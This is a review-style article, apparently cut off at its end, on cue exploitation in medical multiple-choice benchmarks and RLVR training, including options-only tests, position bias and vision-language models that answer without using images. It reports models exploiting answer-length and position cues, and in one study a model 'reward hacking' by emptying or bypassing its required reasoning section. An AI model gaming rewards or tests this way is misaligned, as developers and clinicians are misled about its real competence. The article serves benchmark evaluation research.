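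With the mix of three, four and five options in these exams, the longest option would be the key about 23% of the time by chance. If the raters counted every question whose key was the longest option, their figure means that a student who always chose the longest option would do slightly worse than one who guessed. If they counted only conspicuously long keys, the cue might help, depending on how often a distractor was conspicuously long too. A cue's usefulness to a model in training depends on how often following it leads to the key, which can't be worked out from a count of flawed questions.

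Veterinary exams at one university may also not be representative of MedQA and MedMCQA. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Exams that educators wrote for students had fewer writing flaws than questions from crowdworkers or programs. MedQA draws on licensing exams, so it may have fewer of these flaws too.

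Key positions are the one cue with exact figures for the medical datasets. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, counted how often each letter is correct, in per cent:

| Questions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, training | 25.4 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 23.4 |
| MedQA, test | 27.7 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| MedMCQA, training | 29.3 | 26.2 | 23.2 | 21.3 |
| MedMCQA, validation | 32.2 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 19.7 |

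Correct answers in the MedQA training questions are spread almost evenly across the option letters. In MedMCQA, always answering A earns the reward 29.3% of the time in training and scores 32.2% on the validation questions, which researchers usually use for testing. A model that learned to favor A would therefore appear slightly better at medicine on both sets. The training advantage, about four points above chance, is small compared with what eliminating options can offer, and a developer can remove it by reordering the options.

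PubMedQA's training questions contain a different kind of cue, because a program labelled them by checking for negation in each article's conclusion. If an article concludes that a drug does not shorten hospital stays, the question becomes whether the drug shortens them, and the label is no. The model sees the rest of the abstract, where the results probably include a phrase such as "did not differ". A model that answers no when it finds such a phrase, and yes otherwise, may often earn the reward without considering the study's size or the quality of its design. A rule that looks only for negation also has no obvious way of producing a "maybe". An editor can shorten a correct option that is too long, but rewording the options would not remove this cue, because it comes from the labelling rule.

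### Hiding the question

A dataset can contain cues that a model ignores. The simplest test of whether a model uses them is to show it the options without the question. A model that is only guessing will get about 25% of four-option questions right, so a higher score means something in the options points to the correct answer.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran this and several related tests on 27 models, including 11 reasoning models, which always write out reasoning before they answer. The 15 benchmarks included MedMCQA and others on school science, common sense, mathematics, programming and economics. Open models answered up to 5,000 questions from most datasets, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o answered up to 1,000.

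With the question hidden, most models scored above chance, and every reasoning model outscored every model without built-in reasoning. The Qwen3 family did best, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 percentage points above chance. Some models without built-in reasoning scored below chance, which suggests that features of the options drew them towards wrong answers. The results also depended heavily on the dataset. The options revealed the answer more often in benchmarks that began as multiple-choice tests than in mathematics problems to which researchers had added options later.

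Cocchieri and colleagues ran the options-only test on medical questions in 2026. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing would give 25:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medical subjects of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.0 | 36.6 | 48.4 |

These scores are high for an exam without questions, but cues are only one possible cause. The instructions told the models that they had been trained on the dataset and should recall the answer, or guess if they could not. A model that saw the test questions during training could do well without using any cue in the wording. Cocchieri and colleagues also moved every correct answer to position D, and the MedQA scores became 39.6%, 42.7% and 40.3%, so a preference for the positions where correct answers usually appear explains little of the result.

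GPT-5-mini's written reasoning shows that its correct answers had mixed causes. One hidden question asked how quickly alginate, a material for dental impressions, forms a gel. GPT-5-mini wrote that it recalled a question about how long a muscle relaxant lasts, so it chose "3-4 mins" and was right by luck. Another set of options listed a foot brace, two operations and reassurance. GPT-5-mini worked out that the patient was probably a baby with a flexible inward-turning forefoot, which usually resolves by itself, and correctly chose reassurance. It also wrote that it was recalling a MedQA question, so it may have remembered the case or inferred it.

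### Do harder options give less away?

Raman and colleagues compared options-only scores on MMLU, which has four options, with those on MMLU-Pro, which has ten and is supposed to have harder distractors. To put both on one scale, they used:

normalised score = (number of options × accuracy − 1) ÷ (number of options − 1)

When accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, both 32.5% with four options and 19% with ten become 0.1.

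Nearly all the models without built-in reasoning scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but their scores stayed between about 0.05 and 0.10. Two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models often scored lower on MMLU-Pro too, but they still gained more from its options than the other models gained from MMLU's. Raman and colleagues conclude that harder distractors are not a reliable remedy. That seems fair, although it doesn't make them useless, since most models did score lower on MMLU-Pro. The two benchmarks also differ in more than their distractors, because the makers of MMLU-Pro removed many questions that were easy for models.

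None of this contradicts the training results of Guo and colleagues, who chose distractors to fool the particular model they were about to train. An options-only test on their curated questions would show whether stronger distractors also leave fewer cues in the wording. Guo and colleagues judge a distractor's strength by which wrong options the model picks, but according to a summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for the 2026 ICML conference, the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made.

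### When success without the question is legitimate

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute the usual interpretation of options-only scores. They point out that students with partial knowledge also make informed guesses from the options, and that this can require the skills the exam is meant to test.

Researchers gave 12 models questions from three general benchmarks, with and without the question text. Writing out reasoning first significantly raised accuracy on the complete questions in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations, but raised options-only accuracy in only 15. More reasoning effort made the reasoning much longer but barely improved the options-only scores. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit cues, one would expect larger gains with the question hidden.

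The researchers then classified 180 pieces of options-only reasoning from three models on ARC, a school science benchmark. Sometimes the models relied on shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers on ARC, but on MMLU they didn't predict whether an answer was right or wrong.

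This is good evidence that a high options-only score does not prove that a model relies on tricks, but it assumes that the written reasoning fairly reflects how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks on that assumption and still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence. They also could not rule out that models had seen some of the questions before.

The argument is also weaker for a clinical case than for a science fact. In the question about the pregnant patient with burning urination, the options are all antibiotics, so anyone who knows some pharmacology can infer that the question concerns an infection. Working out from there that nitrofurantoin is the likely correct answer would take skill and a good deal of medical knowledge. For training purposes it would still be a shortcut, because it skips the patient's temperature, the absence of kidney tenderness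 and the stage of her pregnancy, which the examiners wanted candidates to interpret.

This reasoning can at least help exam writers repair a question. Given only the options for an ARC item about a heat-producing reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the others were kitchen items. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also correct, and the model no longer found the right answer from the options alone.

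### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the options tests whether a model favors certain positions. The researcher presents each question several times with the options in different orders. A model that can work out the answer will choose the same text every time, but one that always answers A will choose whichever text comes first, so its accuracy will fall to chance.

Cocchieri and colleagues used a simpler version that always moves the correct answer to D, its rarest position in the medical datasets. Large models' accuracy changed little. Averaged over the three question sets, GPT-5-mini went from 90.6% to 90.1%, and Llama-3.3-70B rose from 82.4% to 83.9%. Some small models did worse, such as MediPhi-3.8B, a medical model, which fell from 56.7% to 48.2% on MedMCQA, the dataset whose correct answers are most skewed towards A. A model biased towards D would score higher on this test, so a full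 shuffle is more informative.

A model can pass either version and still depend on cues in the text. Moving an overlong correct option to position D doesn't make it any shorter, and "allergic reaction" still fits grammatically after a question stem that ends in "an".

A drop in accuracy may not reflect a gap in medical reasoning. When Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the option letters with Roman numerals but kept the options in the same order, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by almost ten points, to 80.8%. Removing the labels altogether lowered accuracy by only about one point. The larger drop more likely came from how the model, or the program that read its answers, handled the labels.

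### Replacing the key with "none of the above"

If a model knows that the right treatment is missing from the list, it should be able to say so. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this in a short study published in JAMA Network Open. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced each key with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was now correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini held up best, and Llama-3.3-70B did worst:

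| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, key replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 |

The paper's text and table differ on which of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 18 answers, which lost 23 and which lost 25. The limits of the confidence intervals also all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, so the intervals may come from an earlier version of the test set. For most models, the drops are far too large for either problem to matter much.

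Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that truly reasons should keep its score. But the task does change. A candidate who could recognise the best option and stop in the original must be confident enough to reject three plausible treatments in the new version. Rush and colleagues note that guidelines for exam writers discourage "none of the above" for all but very experienced authors, and that seasoned students tend to dismiss it as filler. Testing doctors on the same 68 questions would have shown how much of the drop is specific to language models.

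The design also lacks a control, because "None of the other answers" was correct in every modified question. A model that always chose that option would have scored 100%, and one that habitually avoided it would have seemed unable to reason.

*ReMedQA* repeats the experiment on a larger scale, and its results suggest that avoidance is a problem. On 1,259 MedQA questions, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, close to its result in the smaller study. GPT-5-mini fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, fell from 65.7% to 4.7%. Random guessing would have scored around 25%, but MedGemma-4B almost never chose the new option. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach models to assume that one of the listed answers is right. RLVR on ordinary exam questions would reward the same assumption, so a worse score on this test after training would not necessarily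 mean that the model had learned to exploit cues.

Some of the lost points may be due to flaws in the questions. Exams often ask for the best of several acceptable treatments, and once the best is removed, the next best may be a defensible answer. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 questions after the clinician checked them. Cocchieri and colleagues describe an expert's review of open answers, but no comparable review of these substitutions.

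Raman and colleagues used a better-balanced design. They replaced the correct answer with "No other option is correct" in one of every k questions, where k is the number of options, and replaced a distractor with it in the rest. Always choosing it would therefore score no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose it in 58% of the questions where it was right and 6% of those where it was wrong. The model did not simply avoid or favor the option, but it still missed many of the questions where that option was right.

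They also added the option "no other option is correct" to the options-only test, where the question is hidden. Reasoning models' lead over the other models shrank from 12.63 points to 5.29, partly because they chose the new option 55.82% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Judging by their written reasoning, they often treated the task as a trick question.

### Reasoning before the options appear

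Another way to limit the use of cues is to show the model the options only after it has reasoned about the question and reached an answer. If it must then pick a letter without further reasoning, it can match its answer to an option but has little opportunity to work backwards from the list.

Raman and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the options are there from the start. They gave a model credit in the delayed version if either its free answer or its letter was right, because several models worked out the correct answer and then picked the wrong letter. They also subtracted what each model could achieve from the options alone:

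benefit of seeing the options with the question = (usual accuracy − options-only accuracy) − (delayed accuracy − 1/k)

For example, a model might score 85% in the usual arrangement, 35% from four options alone and 65% with delayed options. The benefit is (85 − 35) − (65 − 25) = 10 percentage points. These points come from combining the options with the question, for instance by testing each treatment against the patient's symptoms. The benefit was positive for all but one of the models in this comparison.

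The test works badly for reasoning models because most of them start reasoning again when the options appear. They did better with delayed options than in the usual arrangement, helped by the second round of reasoning and by the credit for either answer. Raman and colleagues could force Qwen3 models to choose immediately by switching their reasoning off. These models then benefited more from the options than any model without built-in reasoning.

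A model can benefit from seeing the answer options in this test for legitimate reasons. A doctor who sees a list of treatments may remember a drug interaction she had overlooked, and checking each option against the case is sound practice. The test shows that the model needed the list, which matters if its future users will not supply one.

### Removing the options, and the measure E

The most direct comparison is with the open-answer version, where the model gets the question and no options at all. Accuracy usually falls, but part of that fall is trivial, because nobody can guess a letter when there are no letters. Raman and colleagues define a measure, E, that allows for this:

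E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy in free text, and k is the number of options. If a model scores 80% with four options and 60% in free text, then E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

A model that can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses blindly on the other 40% should score 60% + 40% ÷ 4 = 70% on a four-option test. This model scored 80%, so the options raised its score by ten percentage points more than blind guessing would explain.

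In the experiments, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. The gap was larger for reasoning models, and nearly every model scored higher than its free-text accuracy plus guessing would predict. One explanation other than shortcuts is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer, finds that it isn't on the list and picks the nearest option. For reasoning models, this accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without.

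Reasoning models generally had the highest E, but size did not predict it among them. The three highest values belonged to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because of a ceiling effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% in free text, so with four options its E could not exceed 0.17 even with a perfect multiple-choice score. A low E in a strong model may only mean that it had little room to gain.

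The result depends heavily on how the researcher grades free text. Raman and colleagues used a program that required strict matches, after discarding questions whose answers it could not handle. Strict matching suits numbers and formulas, but in medicine it would mark "vitamin B1" wrong if the key said "thiamine". If the model in the example answered 60% of the questions correctly in free text but the program marked only 50% correct, E would rise from 0.10 to 0.175 without any change in the model.

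Cocchieri and colleagues graded more generously and got very different results. One language model matched each free answer to the original options, and a second checked answers that fitted none of them. On their medical questions, GPT-5-mini scored 90.6% with options and 85.8% without, for an E of about 0.01. Llama3-Med42-8B, a small medical model, scored 65.4% with options and 72.0% without, for an E of −0.14. A negative E means that the options lowered accuracy, presumably because the distractors misled the model. Generous grading has its own bias, since a grader that can see the options may match a vague answer to the nearest one.

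GPT-5-mini's results also show why no single test is enough. It answered 44.1% of MedQA correctly from the options alone, yet adding the options to the questions raised its score hardly more than knowledge and guessing would explain. It may use cues mainly on questions it could have answered anyway. An options-only score measures what a model can extract from the options alone, while E comes closer to measuring how much the final score depends on them.

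### Does RLVR make models use these cues more?

The higher scores of reasoning models do not show that reinforcement learning taught them to exploit options, because the models being compared also differ in size, original training text and developer. Some of the reasoning models did not learn to reason through RLVR. The DeepSeek models that Raman and colleagues tested are Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Bedi and colleagues also found that removing the correct option affected the two reasoning models least.

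Isolating the effect of RLVR would require testing the same model before and after training, and none of the studies described above does this for cues in medical questions. Balepur and colleagues come closest. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the correct answer directly and another with GRPO, using a reward for reasoning that led to the correct answer. Both copies beat chance with the question hidden. The GRPO copy did better than the other on complete questions, but not much better on options alone. This is weak evidence against the idea that rewarding reasoning especially encourages the use of cues. However, the questions were not medical, and the study compared two trained models, so it does not show how much training changed either one.

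One result on the position of the correct answer compares behavior before and after training. Guo and colleagues found that the preference for A and B grew with two-option training and shrank with ten-option training. This result concerns only the letters, not the wording.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. Suppose a model scores 55% on four-option medical questions before RLVR and 40% on their open-answer versions, so E is 0. After RLVR it scores 70% and 44%, so E is 0.12. Better open-answer performance accounts for 3 of the 15 points gained with options, and the other 12 depend on having the list. Some of those 12 might come from neater answers or from sensible comparison of the options. Running the options-only test before and after training, on questions the model could not have memorised, would help show how many came from cues.

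## Do models trained on questions about medical images use the image?

Developers also use RLVR to train vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about scans, X-rays and microscope slides. The reward still depends on the answer letter, so a model can earn it without using the image if the question text and options are enough to identify the correct answer.

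*Med-R1* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which its trained model was shown a CT scan of an abdomen and asked which abnormality was present: pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) or osteoporosis. The model wrote that the abnormality was not immediately clear, mentioned a large dense mass, and correctly chose urolithiasis. A model that recognised only the abdomen could rule out the lung and sinus diseases, raising its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. If the question had also mentioned sudden pain in the side and blood in the urine, a model could have answered correctly without the scan.

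### Tests that change the image

Researchers can check for this by changing the image and leaving the question alone:

- Removed image: the model gets only the question and the options. A score above chance shows how much the text gives away. However, some models may decline to answer a question about a missing picture, which usually counts as wrong.
- Blank image: a plain grey picture takes the place of the scan, so the input keeps its usual layout.
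- Swapped image: the model gets another patient's scan, for which a different option is correct. If it still gives the original answer, the scan probably didn't decide that answer.
- Contradictory image: the text points to one option and the image to another, such as a history typical of kidney stones beside a scan showing appendicitis. The model's choice shows which source carried more weight. Somebody has to decide beforehand which should, since doctors rely on the history too.

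A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it is provided, because the patient's history and the scan often support the same diagnosis. Tests that remove the image are therefore most informative on questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

As with cues in the options, isolating the effect of RLVR requires testing the model before and after training. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with the right image, and from 45% to 65% with a blank one. The right image adds 15 points before training but only 5 afterwards. The model may have learned to disregard images, or it may have learned enough medicine to work out more answers from the patient's history.

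### How much the text gives away

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, ran the removal test on 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks. They also withheld the question text, with and without the image. These are average accuracies for 13 configurations of open models, on questions where guessing scores about 22%:

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71 |
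| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Question text and options | 53.96 |
| Everything | 62.63 |

Removing the image lowered the models' overall accuracy by less than nine points, and they kept nearly four-fifths of their margin over guessing. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, fell by about 12 points, from 73.3% to 61.6%.

Much of a model's accuracy without the image comes from legitimate medical knowledge, since a good description of a patient can justify a diagnosis before anyone looks at the scan. This becomes a problem when someone treats the full score as a measure of how well the model interprets images.

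Training can help a model extract even more from the text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on several hundred thousand lists of options and some extra data, such as the length of each option, but no questions or images. It scored 57.78% on MedThinkVQA, one of six benchmarks, where guessing scores 20%. A 9-billion-parameter model that also got the question text scored 53.75% across all six benchmarks without seeing an image. These models learned by imitating correct answers, not by RLVR, but their results show that a training signal tied only to the answer key can teach a model to answer image questions without images.

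### What the wording of the options is worth

Wang and colleagues also tested individual cues by having GPT-5.4 edit the options and then comparing accuracy on the original and edited questions. They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Cue | Questions | Average change | GPT-5.4 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key longer than every distractor | 306 | −6.58 | −1.8 | −10.7 |
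| Absolute or conspicuous wording in distractors | 101 | −3.50 | −1.4 | −7.1 |
| Place, direction or similar wording that sets the key apart | 101 | −4.77 | −0.5 | −8.1 |

For the third cue, imagine that one option is "biopsy from the edge of the ulcer" and the rest are plain names of drugs.

An edit counted as a success only if it made at least one distractor five or more characters longer than the key, so it moved the length cue to a wrong answer rather than removing it. Models chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often, so part of the 6.58-point drop probably comes from the new, false cue. When another model shortened the key instead, the tested models, which saw only the options, chose the key 6.79 points less often, which supports the idea that length matters.

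These figures also apply only to questions in which the cue pointed to the correct answer. The correct answer is the single longest option in 21.6% of the questions. If the score on all of those fell by 6.58 points, the overall score would fall by about 1.4 points. Medical reviewers checked 150 of the edited questions and found 142 valid and eight with minor concerns, so bad edits are unlikely to explain much of the drops.

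Some images contain visual cues to the answer, such as an arrow that a radiologist has drawn beside a tumour. Wang and colleagues erased such marks from the images in 200 questions, which lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 3.55 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.05. A model that follows the arrow is using the image, but it skips searching for the abnormality, a skill the question may have been meant to test.

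### Why a model can score below chance without the image

Wang and colleagues then built a harder set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from 4,432 candidates in three of the benchmarks. They checked that the images were available, scored each question for difficulty and dependence on the image, and repaired or dropped questions with shortcuts. They also removed questions when they confirmed that a visible implant or other medical device revealed the answer.

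| What the model received | Accuracy on the 1,000 questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Options only | 12.33 |
| Question text and options | 5.21 |
| Image and options | 28.47 |
| Everything | 26.59 |

Judging by the three source benchmarks, guessing would score between 20% and 26%, far above 5.21%.

The low scores are probably due to how the questions were selected. Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-option questions without seeing the images and gets 200 right by chance. If the researchers discard those 200 because the model didn't need the image, it will score 0% on the other 800 if it repeats its answers, or about 20% if it guesses at random again. Real models fall in between because they tend to repeat their mistakes, and different models often make the same ones. This may also be why adding the question text lowered the score from 12.33% to 5.21%. A misleading patient history can lead many models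 to the same wrong diagnosis, while guesses based on the options alone are more random.

The questions could therefore still contain shortcuts despite the low score, and Wang and colleagues claim only that the set reduces them. Selection also pushed the 5.21% figure down, so the 21-point gap between it and 26.59% doesn't measure how much the image helps. A model not used in the selection would give a fairer comparison.

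The 26.59% accuracy is itself close to guessing. This is partly because the questions are difficult, but selecting difficult questions also tends to select faulty ones. In a separate review of 70 errors, medical experts attributed 29 to the question or its data and 36 to poor image understanding or reasoning. Wang and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that models never use images. On the six original benchmarks, adding the image to the options raised accuracy by 14 points, and models usually did best when given the image, question and options together.

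### Does RLVR make models disregard the image?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues report in *Act as you think* (ACL, July 2026) that RLVR on medical image questions makes models more likely to disregard visual evidence and to give answers that contradict their own written reasoning. The effect was worst for specialised images such as ultrasound and fundus photographs (of the back of the eye). They attribute it to the reward and a shortage of varied training data, and say that the models interpret these images poorly before RLVR.

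Training reinforces whatever earns the reward more often than average, which would explain this pattern. If a model is right 35% of the time when it tries to interpret an ultrasound and 50% of the time when it relies on the text, training will favour relying on the text. With X-rays that the model can already interpret well, training may instead favour using the image.

*CAPO* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team, introduced this training set, Med-Zero-17K. It has about 17,000 questions covering more than 30 types of image and 24 clinical tasks. A language model wrote about 8,000 of them from image captions, and the other 9,000 came from public datasets. The team sampled ten answers per question from the model before training and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This filter keeps questions that produce a training signal,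 but it does not remove those that can be answered from the text alone.

The remedy in the 2025 paper adds two bonuses to a reward of 0.8 for the correct answer. An output earns 0.1 if GPT-4o judges that its reasoning supports its answer. It earns another 0.1 if it is correct and the model's answer to a deliberately corrupted copy of the image is wrong. The paper compares versions of the reward for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five sets of medical image questions (accuracies in per cent):

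| Reward in training | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA | OmniMedVQA | MMMU medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| Correct answer only | 74.1 | 74.8 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 57.2 |
| With reasoning bonus | 76.9 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 59.7 |
| With image bonus | 76.5 | 75.5 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 58.4 |
| With both bonuses | 78.5 | 79.1 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 60.0 |

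Rewarding only the correct answer raised four scores and slightly lowered the fifth, on OmniMedVQA. The drop fits the claim that ordinary RLVR weakens the use of images, but it is weak evidence because all these scores come from runs with the right image. The drop is also small compared with a discrepancy in the paper, which reports the OmniMedVQA score with both bonuses as 70.5% in one table and 69.2% in another. The explanation that the untrained model has a poor understanding of these images fits ultrasound better than fundus photographs. The model scored only 33.4% on ultrasound but 73.3% on fundus photographs, which was above its average.

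The image bonus, as the paper defines it, can't on average favour correct outputs that relied on the image over those that didn't. The answer to the corrupted image is sampled separately, so every correct output to a given question has the same chance of earning the bonus, and GRPO only compares outputs to the same question. The gains in the table may be due to chance differences between training runs, or to code that differs from the formula.

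A bonus that scores each output's reasoning against the image would avoid this. *MedAD-R1* (2026), which trains models to detect abnormalities in medical images, proposes one based on whether the image supports the reasoning and whether the reasoning supports the answer. Such a bonus is only as reliable as the judge that awards it. Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that rewarding consistency works much better than trying to judge whether the reasoning is correct.

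### Training on text to answer questions about images

If image questions mainly reward medical knowledge, training without images might work nearly as well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, compared the two using Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One set of 16,512 text-only questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and a third exam collection, HeadQA. The other had 115,456 questions about images from PMC-VQA, which GPT-3.5 had written from the figures and captions of journal articles. All the tests were image benchmarks:

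| Test | 3B: untrained | 3B: text | 3B: images | 7B: untrained | 7B: text | 7B: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 44.77 | 47.32 | 54.22 | 49.30 | 50.67 | 55.38 |
| MMMU medical | 44.12 | 52.16 | 48.43 | 52.94 | 56.86 | 55.29 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.69 | 22.90 | 21.51 | 18.89 | 24.43 | 24.11 |
| PathVQA | 61.96 | 62.28 | 51.61 | 65.39 | 66.83 | 57.09 |
| SLAKE | 61.30 | 63.38 | 75.56 | 65.71 | 65.79 | 66.59 |
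| VQA-RAD | 62.01 | 71.08 | 62.38 | 68.75 | 64.71 | 63.48 |
| Average | 49.14 | 53.19 | 52.28 | 53.50 | 54.88 | 53.66 |

Text-only training has the higher average for both models, by about one point. That lead depends on PathVQA, where training on images lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Without PathVQA, training on images leads by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one. Part of that advantage comes from PMC-VQA, the source of the image training questions. Without either benchmark, text-only training leads by about half a point. The two kinds of training are roughly tied, which is surprising for tests meant to be about images.

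Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the data. Experts wrote the exam questions, while the GPT-3.5 questions may be simplistic or wrong. The models also went through the text questions five times but the image questions only once. A third possible explanation is that textual knowledge raises scores on the benchmarks. The larger model gained most from text-only training on MMMU and MedXpertQA-MM, which Wang and colleagues included in their audit of what models can answer without images. The smaller model's results fit this explanation less well, because it gained most on VQA-RAD. Repeating the tests with blank images would help separate these explanations.

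### Training without written reasoning

Lai and colleagues compared models trained to describe the image before answering with models trained to answer directly. Having to describe the image might make a model use it more carefully. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on questions from OmniMedVQA, which covers eight types of image. Each training run used one type, and the test covered all eight.

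In the version with written reasoning, the model earned one reward for using the required tags and another for choosing the correct letter. In the version without reasoning, it was prompted for only a letter in answer tags and got no reward if it wrote anything outside them. Average accuracy was 69.91% with reasoning and 72.48% without.

Those averages include tests on the type of image used in training, where scores were between 92% and 100%. Leaving those tests out gives averages of 66.1% with reasoning and 68.8% without, so the models trained to answer directly did transfer better to new types of image. Ultrasound was the exception, with models trained on other types scoring 51.2% with reasoning and 47.9% without.

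The advantage did not extend to new tasks. Lai and colleagues also trained models on one of five tasks at a time, such as diagnosing a disease or naming a body part. Direct answering had a slightly better overall average, 75.22% against 74.64%, but on the tasks left out of training, both averages were about 69.5%.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason from everyday images and text, and that this reasoning goes wrong on medical images because it wasn't given good examples. The urolithiasis answer, with its dubious dense mass, may be an example of this. But the two versions also differed in their prompts and rewards. Many of the questions also require only recognition, such as telling a CT scan from an MRI scan, so written reasoning has little to add. The comparison also doesn't show which version relied more on the image, because a direct answer can come from the wording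 of the options as easily as a reasoned one can.

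## What do models do when the layout of the answer is part of the reward?

Suppose a model early in training writes eight answers to one question under the three-level rule of Zhang and colleagues. The mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.696, so GRPO gives these advantages:

| Output | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty layout | 4 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Required layout, wrong letter | 3 | 0 | +0.54 |
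| Required layout, right letter | 1 | 1 | +1.98 |

Training makes all three wrong answers more likely, and together they receive about 45% of the upward push. Under the boxed-letter rule, each would have had an advantage of −0.38.

The group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of faulty layouts, divided by eight. A wrong answer in the correct layout therefore gets a positive advantage whenever faulty layouts outnumber correct answers, which is common at the start of training and rare later. This probably does little lasting harm to the model's medical knowledge, because the wrong letters differ from one question to the next while the layout is always the same. The model learns the layout first. In mathematics, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that training with a reward for format alone matched training with a reward for correct answers for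 about 15 steps, then stopped improving the model.

GRPO is only an illustration here, but PPO, which Zhang and colleagues used, pushes the model in the same direction. If PPO's second network predicts a reward of about −0.4, a reward of 0 is better than predicted.

Some designers deliberately reward layout even when the answer is wrong. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which also trains on multiple-choice questions, gives 2 points for the right option and 1 point for an explanation section followed by an answer section, whether or not the answer is right. The layout point is meant to keep the model showing its reasoning, but checking that the explanation section is present doesn't establish that it explains anything.

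### Training a small model on MedQA

Zhang and colleagues tested whether medical reasoning would emerge from RLVR alone, as mathematical reasoning had in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model with no instruction tuning, and trained it on the MedQA training questions for ten epochs.

They describe six stages of training, each with an example:

1. The model ignores the layout. Asked about the next step for a man in the emergency department, it argues briefly for supportive therapy and uses no tags.
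2. It uses the tags but writes at length, going through the options for a man whose kidneys are failing after a heart procedure.
3. It keeps to the layout and becomes more concise.
4. It gives the answer at the start of the reasoning section, which shrinks drastically. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, the section consists of one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment.
5. It reasons before the opening tag. For a woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, it goes through the options step by step, then puts only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" inside the reasoning tags.
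6. It moves the reasoning back inside the tags and explains more briefly, though some outputs still show the earlier habits.

Zhang and colleagues call the fourth and fifth stages reward hacking. With so few examples, it is hard to tell how common each behaviour was, and the boundaries between stages are presumably a matter of judgement.

The examples for the third and sixth stages answer the same question, which asks what drug to add to aspirin for a 65-year-old man with hypertension, asthma and acute chest pain. The third-stage answer recommends clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then dismisses the other four options in nearly identical wording, even though one of them, propranolol, is a beta-blocker. His asthma is a good reason to avoid propranolol, but the answer doesn't mention it. The sixth-stage answer cites his heart condition and a measurement of his heart function as reasons for an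 anti-clotting drug, and chooses clopidogrel. It is tidier and no longer contradicts itself, but it is hardly better medicine because it still leaves out the asthma.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the model checked or corrected itself, and its reasoning stayed much shorter than is usual in mathematics and programming. They suggest that multiple-choice questions may require less reasoning.

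### The 8-point advantage

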